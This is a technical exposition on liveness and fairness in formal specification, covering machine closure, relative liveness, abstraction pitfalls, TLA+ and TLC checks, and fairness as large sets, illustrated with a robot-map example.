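A goal that a system satisfies within fairness may still fail under a particular fairness assumption. Strong fairness, a common assumption, requires the system to take a transition infinitely often if that transition is enabled infinitely often. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper give the example of a system that chooses freely between the letters a and b at every step, where the goal is for a to eventually occur twice in a row. The goal is attainable after any finite sequence, because the system can always add "aa". The smallest implementation has one state and two transitions, one for each letter. The sequence "abab…" uses both transitions infinitely often, so it is strongly fair, but it never contains "aa".

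The implementation needs two states, one for when the last letter was a and one for when it was not, with either letter possible in both. It can produce exactly the same sequences as before, but producing an a after an a is now a separate transition. A strongly fair run enters the first state infinitely often, because an a is always possible in the other state. It must then also take the transition that produces a second a in a row.

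Theorem 5.1 shows that extra memory of this kind is always enough when B is the set of behaviours of a finite-state system with no built-in fairness condition and P is a property that some Büchi automaton recognises. If P is a relative liveness property of B, then some finite-state implementation has exactly the behaviours in B, and all its strongly fair runs satisfy P.

The proof applies the closure construction to a Büchi automaton for B ∩ P, which gives an automaton that accepts C(B ∩ P). By Lemma 4.4, B ∩ P has the same prefixes as B, so C(B ∩ P) = C(B). Since B is a safety property here, C(B) = B.

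It remains to show that strongly fair runs satisfy P. The automaton is finite, so any infinite run visits some state infinitely often. Under strong fairness, the run takes every transition out of that state infinitely often, so it visits each successor infinitely often and, by induction, every state reachable from it. Every state the construction keeps has a path to a formerly accepting state, so the run visits such a state infinitely often and satisfies P.

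The new implementation usually has many more states than the most compact one. It may also store a commitment about the future. Alur and Henzinger's *Local Liveness for Compositional Modeling of Fair Reactive Systems* gives an example in which a system displays 0 or 1 at each step, and the goal is that from some point on it always displays 1. Remembering past digits does not help, because the system is always free to display another 0. Alur and Henzinger add a third state, which also displays 1, and the system never leaves it. A fairness condition on the transitions into this state forces the system to enter it eventually.

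The set of possible digit sequences is the same as before. But once the system has entered the third state, it can no longer display 0, although an observer who sees only the digits cannot tell that this has happened. Theorem 5.1 therefore preserves the set of behaviours but not the choices open to the system at each moment.

### Goals that are attainable separately

The correct server satisfies "infinitely often a result" within fairness. It also satisfies the opposite goal, "from some point on, never a result", because after any finite behaviour it can lock the resource and leave it locked. By Theorem 5.1, each goal has an implementation that meets it, but no implementation meets both. So, despite its name, satisfaction within fairness means only that the goal always remains attainable.

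Ultes-Nitsche (2002), in *Do We Need Liveness?*, defends a more generous reading. He approximates a liveness property by a safety property, relative to a system's behaviour, so that only an infinitely long observation could reveal a system that satisfies the approximation but not the property. Since nobody can observe a system forever, he concludes that we must deem the property to hold once the approximation does. The server is a problem for this argument, because no finite observation rules out the opposite goal either. A client waiting for a result also has a practical reason to care which of the two implementations is running.

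As with the closure, a reviewer therefore has to test several goals as a conjunction. For a robot with no basement on its map, "visit the lab infinitely often" and "eventually stay in the hall forever" could each pass when tested alone, but no behaviour satisfies both.

Alur and Henzinger use a game to describe a condition stricter than machine closure. For machine closure, an opponent supplies a finite behaviour and the designer must extend it to an infinite one that meets the goal. In the stricter game, the two players take turns adding finite pieces forever, and the designer wins if the resulting infinite behaviour meets the goal. On the correct server, the designer can secure infinitely many results by adding one at every turn, but cannot secure "never again a result" because the opponent can also add one at every turn. Alur and Henzinger call a condition "locally live" if the designer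 can win this game with it, and they prove that the conjunction of two locally live conditions is also locally live.

In *Defining Fairness*, Völzer, Varacca and Kindler (2005) likewise propose, for a given system, a class of fairness properties that is closed under countable intersection. The class cannot contain both a goal and its opposite, because their intersection is empty.

Probability also separates the server's two goals. If the correct server picks each available action with a fixed positive probability, it sends infinitely many results with probability 1. The opposite goal has probability 0, even though it is a relative liveness property. *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems* (2013) compares this probabilistic standard with a topological one, which requires the satisfying behaviours to form a "large" set, not just a dense one. For finite systems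 and goals that Büchi automata can express, the two standards agree under a broad class of probability measures.

### When an abstraction gives the wrong verdict

Complete models of real systems are often too large to examine, so engineers hide some of the actions and check a smaller model. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper do this with the server, keeping only the actions *request*, *result* and *reject*. The correct server then becomes a loop in which either a result or a rejection follows each request.

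The faulty server becomes the same loop. To ensure this, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper also let it reject requests while the resource is free. Without this addition, a rejection followed by a result would show that the server could unlock the resource. In the loop, "infinitely often a result" is a relative liveness property, because the next request can always lead to a result. It is also a relative liveness property of the correct server, but not of the faulty one.

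The error arises because hiding actions can merge prefixes that have different futures. Initially, the faulty server can still send results. After *lock* it cannot, but hiding *lock* makes the two situations look identical. Relative liveness depends on what the system can do after each prefix, and the abstraction may lose that information. An ordinary requirement on all behaviours does not have this problem. If every abstract behaviour satisfies the requirement, so does every concrete one, once the formula has been adapted to skip hidden actions.

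If the abstract model never reaches a point where no visible action can follow, then any goal that is a relative liveness property of the concrete system is also one of the abstract system. In that case, a reviewer can trust a negative verdict on the abstract model, but a positive verdict can be wrong unless a further condition holds.

Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper's condition is that the abstraction must be "weakly continuation-closed". For every finite behaviour w of the concrete system, compare two sets:

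- the continuations that the abstract model allows after the visible part of w;
- the visible parts of the continuations that the concrete system really has after w.

The abstract model may allow more continuations than the system does, but from any point the system must be able to produce some further visible sequence after which both allow the same continuations.

Suppose the correct server has received a request while the resource was locked and has decided to refuse it. The abstract model includes only the request, so it still allows a result, but the server can only reject. After the rejection, the two agree again, since the server can unlock the resource before the next request. The condition is weak in that it permits this temporary disagreement. With the faulty server, disagreement after *lock* is permanent because, however many rejections follow, the abstract model still allows a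 result after the next request and the server does not.

When the condition holds, the goal is a relative liveness property of the abstract system if and only if the adapted goal is one of the concrete system. The condition is also necessary for the abstraction to give the correct result for every property, including those that no LTL formula expresses.

Checking the condition can be as hard as the problem the abstraction was supposed to avoid. Ultes-Nitsche and St James (2000), in *Weakly Continuation-Closed Abstractions can be Defined on Trace Reductions*, note that the check requires, in principle, the complete state space of the concrete system, which is usually infeasible to construct, and they look for a way to use a reduced state space instead. An engineer who has only the abstract model of the server cannot tell which version it came from.

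### Absolute liveness

Despite the similar name, absolute liveness does not depend on a system. Alpern and Schneider attribute the notion to A. P. Sistla. A property is absolutely live if at least one behaviour satisfies it and adding any finite prefix to a satisfying behaviour gives another satisfying behaviour. "Eventually reach the lab" and "visit the lab infinitely often" are both absolutely live, because adding a detour at the start of a route does not remove any later visits to the lab.

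Every absolutely live property is a liveness property, but some liveness properties are not absolutely live. Alpern and Schneider's example is the guarantee that every request eventually receives service. A behaviour with no requests and no service satisfies this guarantee, but the same behaviour with a single request added at the front violates it, because that request never receives service. They rejected absolute liveness as a general definition of liveness for this reason.

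Absolute liveness does not imply relative liveness either, as "eventually reach the lab" on the robot's original map shows.

The implication does hold for a finite-state system without built-in fairness conditions if every state is reachable from every other and at least one behaviour satisfies the goal. From any prefix, the system can return to the start of a satisfying behaviour and then follow it. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses absolutely live goals for agents that learn without being reset, mainly in environments where every state is reachable from every other.

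## Testing a finite-state specification

If S and L have finitely many states between them, a program can decide whether the pair is machine closed. It applies the prefix comparison of Lemma 4.4 by searching a graph:

1. Build a transition system for S. This is a finite graph whose infinite paths from the initial states are exactly the behaviours in S.
2. Build a Büchi automaton for L.
3. Form the product. Its states are pairs of a system state and an automaton state, and a pair has a transition to another when the system can take the step and the automaton can read the result. A pair is accepting if its automaton state is.
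4. Mark every pair from which an accepting run exists. To do this, find the cycles that contain an accepting pair, then mark every pair with a path to such a cycle.
5. Check that every prefix of S has at least one run in the product that ends in a marked pair. A prefix with no such run is a hidden prohibition.

The last step is easy if the automaton for L is deterministic, meaning that it has exactly one possible move for each state it reads. Each prefix then has exactly one run, so the program only has to check that every reachable pair is marked. Any unmarked reachable pair is a dead state.

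A nondeterministic automaton can have several runs on the same prefix, and some may fail only because of a wrong guess. Suppose the robot's goal is "from some point on, stay in the hall". No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this goal, so the automaton has to guess when the final stay begins. After "dock, hall, lab", the run that guessed at the first visit to the hall has failed, and its pair has no mark. The run that has not yet guessed can still succeed, because the robot can return to the hall and stay there. Checking each pair separately would therefore wrongly report a hidden prohibition.

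For a nondeterministic automaton, the program therefore compares the set of prefixes of S with the set of those that have a run ending in a marked pair. For each prefix, it can record the set of automaton states that belong to a marked pair. If this set becomes empty, the prefix is a hidden prohibition. An automaton with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets, so the test can require a lot of computation.

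### The robot's six product states

"Eventually reach the lab" needs only a deterministic automaton with two states, one for before the first visit and one for after. The product has the same six reachable states as the automaton used to compute the closure.

| Place | Lab visited? | Possible next states | Accepting run exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | no | hall (no) | yes |
| hall | no | hall (no), lab (yes), basement (no) | yes |
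| basement | no | basement (no) | **no** |
| lab | yes | hall (yes) | yes |
| hall | yes | hall (yes), lab (yes), basement (yes) | yes |
| basement | yes | basement (yes) | yes |

The only dead state is the one where the robot is in the basement and has not made the visit, and the shortest path to it is "dock, hall, basement". The reviewer should show this path to whoever wrote the specification and ask whether the robot may take it. If it may, the goal is wrong. Otherwise, the list of moves is missing a rule.

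An ordinary model checker, a program that checks a model of a system against a property, may give a less useful answer. If S does not guarantee L, it returns one infinite behaviour as a counterexample. For the robot this could be "dock, hall, hall, …", which shows only that the robot can wait. Kupferman and Vardi (2015), in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, therefore propose returning a finite prefix after which every continuation within the system violates L.

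### What the test costs

Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper prove (Theorem 4.6) that deciding relative liveness is PSPACE-complete when nondeterministic Büchi automata describe the system and the goal. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though the program may need exponential time. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

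The hardness comes from the problem of deciding whether one ordinary finite automaton, which reads finite words, accepts every word that another accepts. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* gives an explicit construction for the special case of deciding whether an automaton A accepts every finite word. The construction adds a new letter b to mark the end of a word. If A accepts the word before the first b, the new Büchi automaton accepts any continuation, and otherwise it accepts none. Every finite sequence therefore has an accepted continuation exactly when A accepts every word, since if A rejects a word u, then u followed by b has no accepted continuation. When S allows all sequences, a test for machine closure would thus also decide whether A accepts every word, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

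Theorem 4.6 also states the PSPACE bound for goals written as LTL formulas, but this part is wrong. Its proof relies on the fact that a program can build automata for a formula and its negation within the memory limit. But the test has to recognise prefixes that cannot be extended to satisfy the formula, and an automaton for the negation does not do this. For example, "dock, hall" begins a behaviour that never reaches the lab, but it also begins one that does. Kupferman and Vardi prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for LTL, so in the worst case the memory required is exponential in the length of the formula. Muscholl and Walukiewicz had found a proof for ordinary liveness in 2012, which they published with Diekert in 2015.

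These bounds matter less when the goal is short. In Kupferman and Vardi's algorithm, the exponential factors depend only on the goal, and the running time is linear in the size of the transition system. A prefix determines the system's current state, so the algorithm needs sets only for the automaton's states. The two-state automaton for "eventually reach the lab" adds little computation.

For large specifications, the main obstacle is usually the size of the transition system. A program with 30 Boolean variables can have more than a billion states, and even a linear-time algorithm has to visit them. A long goal can also make the counterexample too long to read. In the worst case, the shortest hidden prohibition is exponentially long in the size of a Büchi automaton for the goal, and doubly exponentially long in the size of an LTL formula.

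Kupferman and Vardi's results on random behaviour provide a check that settles some LTL goals with less memory, only a polynomial amount. The system chooses each step at random, and every available step has a positive probability. If the resulting behaviour satisfies L with probability 1, there is no hidden prohibition, because otherwise the system would, with positive probability, follow a prefix that rules out L. The exact probabilities do not affect the answer. A probability below 1 leaves the question open, because a relative liveness property can have probability 0. The correct server's goal "from some point on, never a result" is an example.

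### Shortcuts in branching-time logic

A reviewer can test for two common goals without building the product by using branching-time logic, which describes the choices open to a system at each state. Its formulas combine the temporal operators with A, "on all paths", and E, "on some path". EF g means that some path from the current state reaches a state where g is true, which may be the current state itself. AG EF g means that EF g is true in every reachable state.

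AG EF g is an exact test for the goal "infinitely often g", provided every state has a successor. If the formula holds, the system can go from any reachable state to a state where g is true, take one more step, and repeat this forever. If it fails, some reachable state has no path to a state where g is true, so no continuation from there satisfies the goal. The argument also holds for infinite systems, but a program can enumerate all the states only if the system is finite.

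Checking the formula gives the correct result but does not always locate the mistake. Suppose the lab opened only onto the basement. The goal "visit the lab infinitely often" would then be impossible from the start, but EF lab would still be true in the dock, the hall and the lab itself. A checker would therefore report the basement as the first bad state, whereas the product test would leave even the dock unmarked.

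For "eventually g", AG EF g is too strict because it also rejects dead ends that the system enters after g has been true. Here the exact check is that no path free of g leads from an initial state to a state from which g is unreachable:

¬E[¬g U ¬EF g].

Any prefix that already contains g is safe, since every continuation satisfies the goal. Any other prefix is safe as long as g is still reachable.

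| Robot | AG EF lab | ¬E[¬lab U ¬EF lab] |
|---|---|---|
| original map | fails | fails |
| basement allowed only after a visit to the lab | fails | passes |
| no basement | passes | passes |

The robot in the middle row can deliver to the lab and then go down to the basement, from which it cannot reach the lab again. Requiring it to visit the lab infinitely often therefore places a hidden prohibition on this move. The alarm is false if the robot only has to reach the lab eventually, because the delivery has already met that requirement. If the model already includes the variable *seen*, which becomes true at the first visit and stays true, the reviewer can also test "eventually reach the lab" with AG EF *seen*. This test raises no alarm when the robot enters the basement after a delivery.

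### Proving that a goal stays attainable

A specification with infinitely many states, or too many to enumerate, requires a proof. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1995) gives a method for statements of the form "P is always possible", meaning that after any finite behaviour the system has a continuation in which P becomes true. No LTL formula expresses this for systems in general, because an LTL formula is evaluated on one behaviour at a time and possibility depends on the other behaviours the system allows. Lamport's method uses the closure instead.

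The method starts by finding a condition F such that (S, F) is machine closed and S ∧ F implies "infinitely often P". Many fairness conditions form a machine-closed pair with S because of the way they are written, so this part need not require a new proof. Since closure preserves implication,

S = C(S ∧ F) ⇒ C(S ∧ G F P) ⇒ S.

The closure of S ∧ G F P is therefore S, so requiring P infinitely often rules out no finite behaviour, and P is always possible. The same argument works for any liveness goal L. To prove that (S, L) is machine closed, it is enough to find a condition F such that (S, F) is machine closed and F guarantees L.

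Lamport's example has two integer variables, x and y, which start at 0. A step raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, raises or lowers y by 1. The system has infinitely many states. Lamport proves that y = 17 is always possible by giving a plan, which is to move x towards 0 until it gets there and then move y towards 17. F requires that, from some point on, the system takes only steps that follow the plan and keeps taking them while any remain. Since the plan uses only permitted steps and can begin after any finite behaviour, F rules out no prefix. Every behaviour that satisfies S and F eventually reaches y = 17 and stays there.

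A similar plan works for the robot that may enter the basement only after visiting the lab. If it has not yet visited the lab, it goes to the hall and then to the lab. On the original map, no plan can succeed once the robot has entered the basement without first visiting the lab.

Lamport also proves that the method is complete in a limited sense. It can prove every true claim that a state condition is always possible, provided that the closure of the specification is provably S, every valid statement about individual steps is provable, and the logic can express the necessary conditions. The author still has to find a useful plan, because the theorem does not supply one. Lamport knew of no practical way to compute the closure of an arbitrary temporal formula, so the method suits specifications in which the allowed steps and the fairness conditions are already separate.

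Lamport proves possibility properties to check the model. For instance, if a system cannot stop its users from pressing a key, the model should always leave that action possible. Possibility is usually too weak as a requirement on the system itself. In his note *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport observes that a bank's customer wants a cash machine to pay out when they press the right buttons, so it is not enough for a withdrawal to be possible.

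### What the TLA+ tools check

*Tool Support for TLA+* (Merz, 2022) presents three verification tools: TLC, which enumerates states; Apalache, which symbolically checks executions up to a chosen length; and TLAPS, a proof assistant. Helwer (2024) asked the TLA+ mailing list, *Is there a decision procedure for telling whether a spec is machine-closed?* Merz replied that the problem is decidable for finite-state systems but that he knew of no tool that implements the check. Model checkers for branching-time logic, such as NuSMV, can check the two formulas above directly. Lamport writes in his book that developers could build similar tools for TLA, and that doing so might be worthwhile.

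Once a user has found a suitable condition F, TLC can still test whether S ∧ F satisfies L, which is an ordinary liveness check. If (S, F) is machine closed and the check passes, then (S, L) is also machine closed. If the check fails, F was not enough to guarantee L, but (S, L) may still be machine closed.

Checking whether a state is reachable at all is easier. Wayne (2025), in *TLC reports that "temporal properties were violated"*, suggests asserting that the state is never reached and letting TLC find a counterexample. For the robot, the user asserts that *seen* is always false, and TLC returns "dock, hall, lab". TLC stops at the first error, as Merz points out in *How Can I Specify a State Can Be Reachable in TLC?* (2020), so the user should run this check separately from the others. The original map passes this check despite its hidden prohibition, because the check only shows that the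 lab is reachable from the dock.

TLC also counts the different steps it finds for each action. If it finds none from the hall to the lab, the move is never possible, and the model probably contains a mistake.

TLC can give contradictory results for a specification that is not machine closed. *Proving false with fairness* (Lamport, 2019) discusses a user's example in which x starts at 0 and can change only to 1, while a fairness condition requires a step that sets x to 3 for as long as such a step would change x. No behaviour satisfies both parts, so TLC confirms that the specification implies "eventually false". But if the user checks whether it implies "false", TLC reports a violation, because it checks simple safety properties against the safety part alone.

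The robot's specification produces the same kind of error. Suppose the user uses TLC to check whether S ∧ L implies that the robot never enters the basement before visiting the lab. The implication holds, but TLC will report "dock, hall, basement" as a violation because it ignores L for this check. When TLC finds a counterexample to a rule that follows from the whole specification, the counterexample includes a step that S alone allows but S ∧ L forbids.

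Testing for "eventually false" therefore quickly finds a specification that no behaviour satisfies, but it does not find partial restrictions. The robot can reach the lab, so TLC would reject "eventually false" and the user would learn nothing about the basement. For the full test, a user can have TLC write the state graph to a file, then use a separate program to run the five steps on it.

When L consists of fairness conditions, a sufficient condition for machine closure is that the safety part permits each action they mention. TLC can also help to check this. For each such action A, Lamport recommends starting from an invariant Inv of the specification, allowing only A steps, and checking that the safety part permits each one. Starting from the initial states is not a good check, because it succeeds trivially if A cannot happen in them.

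### How the test can mislead

The test is reliable only if the states record all the history that the goal depends on. If a model of the robot records places but not past visits, it merges the two basement states, much as the abstraction of the faulty server merged situations with different futures. A reviewer who treats the merged state as dead will reject the correct route through the lab to the basement, while treating it as harmless means missing the early descent. The product avoids this problem as long as the automaton for L records all the relevant history.

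Bounds on the model can create dead ends that the real specification does not have. In a second example from the same discussion, x starts at 0 and increases by 1 forever, with a fairness condition to keep it moving. The specification is machine closed. To make the model finite, the user told TLC to explore only states with x at most 2. TLC then found only one execution, which stopped when x reached 3 and so broke the fairness condition. Because no fair execution remained, TLC reported that the property "eventually false" held. The user had met both problems in a 500-line model and lost a lot of time to them.

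The same problem would arise if the robot's model counted deliveries and the reviewer stopped the search after three. "Visit the lab infinitely often" would then look unattainable from every state. A counter that stays at three after the third delivery keeps the model finite without cutting off any routes. A bound can also hide genuine dead states beyond it, so neither a pass nor a failure on a truncated model is reliable until the reviewer has checked what happens at the boundary.

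The reviewer has to decide how to represent deadlocks before the test begins, because the product construction assumes that every state has a successor. In TLA+, a system that can take no further step has an infinite behaviour in which nothing changes, which a transition system can represent by a loop from the stuck state to itself. Deleting the stuck state instead can hide the fault the reviewer is looking for. For example, the goal UMLive for the flag algorithm UM says that if a process is able to step at some moment, it must step later, even if it has since become blocked. In the deadlock, the process that raised its flag first is still required to step, because it could have gone ahead until the other raised its flag. With the loop it never can, so the deadlock is a dead state and the test finds the path to it. If the reviewer deletes the deadlocked state, that path is no longer part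 of S, and the test passes.

Even with the loop, a deadlock is a dead state only if the goal fails there. Weak fairness does not require a process to move once it can no longer do so, so UM passes the test for machine closure although it can still deadlock. TLC checks for deadlock separately, and users may have to turn that check off for programs that are meant to terminate. *Specifying Liveness in TLA+* gives the setting, CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE, for its simplest examples. If that line remains in the configuration for an algorithm that should run forever, TLC will not report a deadlock as such, and passing the test for machine closure does not rule one out.

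## Writing liveness so that the condition holds

A designer does not need to test a finished specification for hidden prohibitions if they build its liveness part only from fairness conditions on the program's own steps. A theorem of Lamport's guarantees that such a liveness part is machine closed with the safety part, however many states the program has.

### Weak and strong fairness

An action is a statement about two successive states that describes one kind of step. A prime marks a variable's value in the second state, so x′ = x + 1 describes a step that adds 1 to x. An action is enabled in a state if some second state would make the statement true. Only steps that change a variable count here, since otherwise a program could satisfy a fairness condition by doing nothing.

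Lamport writes the safety part as

S = Init ∧ G [Next].

Init describes the initial states, and the action Next describes every step the program may take. The brackets also allow steps that leave all the variables unchanged, so the program can pause or halt at any point.

The robot's Next consists of four actions: Leave (dock to hall), Deliver (hall to lab), Return (lab to hall) and Descend (hall to basement). Waiting needs no separate action. In this form the robot may also halt in the dock or the lab, which it could not do in the original map, but the hidden prohibition is the same.

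Weak fairness of an action A means that if A stays enabled from some point on, A steps occur infinitely often. Strong fairness demands the same even if A is only enabled infinitely often, with interruptions:

WF(A) = F G enabled(A) ⇒ G F A

SF(A) = G F enabled(A) ⇒ G F A

Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because an action that stays enabled forever is also enabled infinitely often. Three behaviours on the original map show how the conditions differ.

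| Behaviour | WF(Deliver) | WF(Descend) | SF(Descend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes to the hall and waits there forever | violated | violated | violated |
| goes back and forth between hall and lab forever | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| goes from the hall to the basement without a delivery | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

In the second row, Descend is enabled each time the robot is in the hall and disabled each time it is in the lab. Weak fairness therefore never requires the robot to descend, but strong fairness does.

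Programs need strong fairness when processes compete for a shared resource. In Lamport's example, several processes share a lock that a process can take only while no other process holds it. With weak fairness, some waiting process always gets the lock eventually, but a particular process may wait forever because its action is disabled each time another process takes the lock. Strong fairness of each process's "take the lock" action rules this out, since the lock becomes free infinitely often.

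Lamport does not count serving processes in order of arrival as a fairness condition, although in everyday terms a lock that did so would be the fairest. If process q starts waiting before process p but p gets the lock first, the rule is broken after finitely many steps, all of which the program text allows. A designer who wants this order has to add a queue to the safety part.

### Why these conditions exclude no prefix

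Let L be a conjunction of at most countably many conditions, each of the form WF(A) or SF(A). In the version of the theorem in Leslie Lamport's mailing-list post, (S, L) is machine closed if each such action A implies Next in every reachable state of S. This means that the program allows every step that a fairness condition might require. The requirement is met automatically if each A is one of the alternatives in Next, or one of those alternatives with an extra condition added.

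The proof in Lamport's book takes any finite behaviour that satisfies S and continues it as a scheduler would. The scheduler works through a list in which every action appears infinitely often, such as A₁, A₁, A₂, A₁, A₂, A₃, and so on. At each turn it considers the next action on the list:

- If some sequence of permitted steps leads to a state where the action is enabled, the scheduler follows that sequence and then takes the action.
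- If no such sequence exists, the scheduler lets one step pass in which nothing changes.

The resulting infinite behaviour satisfies S, because every action on the list implies Next. It also satisfies strong fairness of each action A. If the scheduler takes A at every one of A's turns, A occurs infinitely often. If the scheduler cannot take A at some turn, no permitted continuation enables A again, so strong fairness of A holds trivially. Since strong fairness implies weak fairness, the behaviour satisfies every condition in L.

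There must be only countably many fairness conditions so that they can be listed. Suppose x may change to any real number at each step, and for each real number r there is a weak fairness condition on the action "set x to r". Every one of these actions is permitted, but a behaviour has only countably many states, so there is some r to which x is never set. The action for that r stays enabled forever but never occurs, so no behaviour satisfies all the conditions. A countably infinite family does not cause this problem and can be useful. Lamport mentions that a program that keeps creating new processes may need a separate fairness condition for each.

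### Actions that the program does not allow

The requirement that A imply Next is easy to overlook because the definition of "enabled" does not mention Next. Lamport's 2000 paper contains an example with the action x′ = −7 and a program in which x starts at 0 and can only increase by 1. The action is enabled in every state the program reaches because a state with x = −7 exists. Weak fairness of the action therefore requires infinitely many steps that the program never allows, so no behaviour satisfies both the program and the fairness condition.

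The robot's designer can make the same mistake by leaving out half of an action. Deliver requires the robot to be in the hall now and in the lab next, so weak fairness of Deliver places no requirement on a robot in the basement. If the designer writes only "in the lab next", the action is enabled wherever the robot is outside the lab, including the basement. Weak fairness of this shorter action is equivalent to "visit the lab infinitely often", so it brings back the hidden rule "never basement".

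*Progress, Justness and Fairness* rules out this mistake by applying each fairness condition to a "task", which is a set of the system's own transitions. A task is enabled in a state only if one of those transitions starts there.

Dropping the condition about being enabled also breaks the guarantee. The plain demand "A infinitely often", known as unconditional fairness, can fail to be machine closed even when the program permits every A step. "Deliver infinitely often" is an example on the original map. Lamport gives an exact test for conditions of the more general form

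F G P ⇒ G F A,

where P is any statement about a single state. This condition is machine closed with S exactly when, from every reachable state, the program can still either take an A step or reach a state where P is false. With Deliver for A and "not yet delivered" for P, the condition amounts to "eventually reach the lab". A robot that goes to the basement too early can do neither, so the test fails. If the robot may enter the basement only after a delivery, the test succeeds.

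### What happens to the deadlock

In the flag algorithm UM, the progress requirement UMLive prevented a process from raising its flag because any process that was enabled even for a moment had to take a step. Under Lamport's replacement, a process must take a step only if it stays enabled until it does. He shows that this is equivalent to weak fairness of the process's steps. These steps are part of Next, so by the theorem the new requirement excludes no prefix.

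The deadlocked run now satisfies the whole specification, because weak fairness does not require a blocked process to take a step. The designer loses the guarantee that the processes keep getting to the resource, which UMLive had made true by assumption. With weak fairness the designer has to prove it, and the proof fails because the deadlock is a counterexample. If the specification describes code that someone will run, losing the guarantee is an advantage, because the code can deadlock.

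The algorithm itself then needs to change. In Lamport's One-Bit algorithm, if process 1 finds process 0's flag up, it lowers its own flag, waits for process 0's to come down, and tries again. Each process has a weak fairness condition on all its steps except the one that leaves the noncritical section, because a process that doesn't need the resource should not have to ask for it. Process 0 then eventually enters the critical section whenever it asks to. Process 1 does too if process 0 eventually stops asking, but otherwise it may wait forever.

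The robot's goal can be rewritten in the same way. Let *seen* again record whether the robot has been in the lab, and consider

WF(¬seen ∧ Next),

which requires the robot to keep moving until it has delivered. If the robot may enter the basement only after a delivery, this condition is equivalent to "eventually reach the lab". Before a delivery the robot is in the dock or the hall, where it always has a permitted move, and after at most two moves it is in the lab. Once it has delivered, the condition demands nothing more, so the robot may wait in the hall or go down to the basement.

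On the original map the two formulas differ. A robot that goes straight to the basement has no move left, so it satisfies the fairness condition without having delivered anything. The pair is machine closed, as the theorem guarantees. Checking whether this specification implies "eventually reach the lab" with a model checker will produce the counterexample "dock, hall, basement" followed by the basement forever. The designer then sees the trap in the map, which was hidden when "eventually reach the lab" was itself the liveness part.

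### Goals that fail together

In a 2000 paper, Lamport defined fairness as machine closure and accepted that even the property "true", which every behaviour satisfies, counts as a fairness property. In his note on the paper, he calls this the only sensible formal definition of fairness. But the conjunction of properties that each meet the definition may not meet it.

On the robot's map without the basement, for example, the conflicting goals "eventually always hall" (F G hall) and "infinitely often lab" (G F lab) are each attainable from every prefix, so each is a fairness property for S by the 2000 definition. No behaviour satisfies both, so adding the second goal to the first turns a machine-closed specification into one that forbids every behaviour.

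The theorem about fairness conditions does not have this weakness, since it covers whole conjunctions. On this map, WF(Leave) ∧ WF(Deliver) is equivalent to "infinitely often lab". Therefore no conjunction of weak and strong fairness conditions on permitted steps can be equivalent to "eventually always hall". If one were, the theorem would imply that the two conjunctions together are machine closed with S. That is impossible, because S has behaviours but none of them satisfies both conjunctions.

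A designer can still express "eventually always hall" by adding a variable and an action, Settle, which the robot can take only in the hall and after which it never leaves. Weak fairness of Leave and Return keeps the robot from halting in the dock or the lab, and strong fairness of Settle then forces it to settle eventually. By the theorem, these conditions are machine closed with the safety part, and they remain so if the designer adds WF(Deliver). But WF(Leave) ∧ WF(Deliver) no longer implies "infinitely often lab", because Deliver is disabled once the robot has settled. The conflict remains, but an ordinary liveness check can now find it, because it appears as a goal that the specification fails to guarantee.

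By Lamport's theorem, one added variable is enough to express a safety property. This extends to properties in general if the specification also includes WF(Next). In the proof, the added variable holds the entire future of the behaviour from the start, and each step only reads the next state from it.

### Fairness properties as large sets

In 2005, five years after Lamport's definition of fairness, Völzer and colleagues proposed a narrower one, under which any combination of countably many fairness properties is again a fairness property. It can be stated using a version of the Banach–Mazur game in which an opponent and a designer take turns extending a finite behaviour within S. L is a fairness property for S if the designer can always make the resulting infinite behaviour satisfy L. On the map without a basement, the designer can guarantee "infinitely often lab" but not "eventually always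 hall", because either player can add a visit to the lab at every turn.

If the designer can secure L, then L is machine closed with S, because the opponent can open with any prefix that S allows. The designer can secure weak and strong fairness of permitted actions by playing as the scheduler in Lamport's proof does. To secure two properties at once, she alternates between her strategies for them and treats everything between two uses of a strategy as the opponent's move. For countably many properties, she uses a list like the scheduler's.

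In his book, Lamport adopts this definition. He calls it the only reasonable one he can see that includes weak and strong fairness, implies machine closure, and is preserved under countable conjunction. Under this definition, machine closure is necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

The game corresponds to a notion of size from topology. Within S, a set of behaviours is open if each member has a prefix whose every continuation in S is also in the set. A set is dense if it contains a continuation of every prefix of a behaviour in S. A set is large, or "co-meager", if it contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. By the Baire category theorem, such an intersection is dense, so a large set forms a machine-closed pair with S.

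"Infinitely often lab" is the intersection of the sets "in the lab at least once", "in the lab at least twice", and so on. On the map without a basement, each of these sets is open and dense, so their intersection is large. "Eventually always hall" is dense but not large. If it were large, its intersection with "infinitely often lab" would be large too, but that intersection is empty. Similarly, the rational and irrational numbers are both dense in the real line and have no number in common, and only the irrationals are large.

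Varacca and Völzer (2006), in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, use this notion to relax the definition of correctness. They call a system "fairly correct" if it meets its specification under some fairness assumption or, equivalently, if the runs that satisfy the specification form a large set. This is stricter than Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper's satisfaction within fairness, which requires only that those runs form a dense set. The robot without a basement satisfies both goals within fairness, but it is fairly correct only for "infinitely often lab".

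### The link with probability

If a finite-state system chooses each step at random, and every available step has a fixed positive probability, then the set of runs that meet a goal expressible by a Büchi automaton is large exactly when it has probability 1. We can see why by combining the system with a deterministic automaton that accepts or rejects a run based only on which states the run visits infinitely often. Some sets of states in this product are terminal, meaning that every state in the set can reach every other and no step leaves the set.

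With probability 1, a random run enters a terminal set and then visits each of its states infinitely often. The designer in the game can steer the run into a terminal set and make it visit each of that set's states infinitely often. If all reachable terminal sets satisfy the goal, the goal has probability 1 and the designer wins. If one of them does not, the random run enters it with positive probability, so the goal has probability less than 1. The opponent can also enter that set with the first move and make the goal fail by visiting all its states at every later turn.

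Suppose that, on the original map, the robot in the hall waits, goes to the lab or goes to the basement with equal probability. Its first move out of the hall is then equally likely to lead to the lab or the basement, so "eventually reach the lab" has probability 1/2. It is not a large set either, since the opponent can send the robot to the basement at once. Without the basement, "infinitely often lab" has probability 1 and "eventually always hall" has probability 0.

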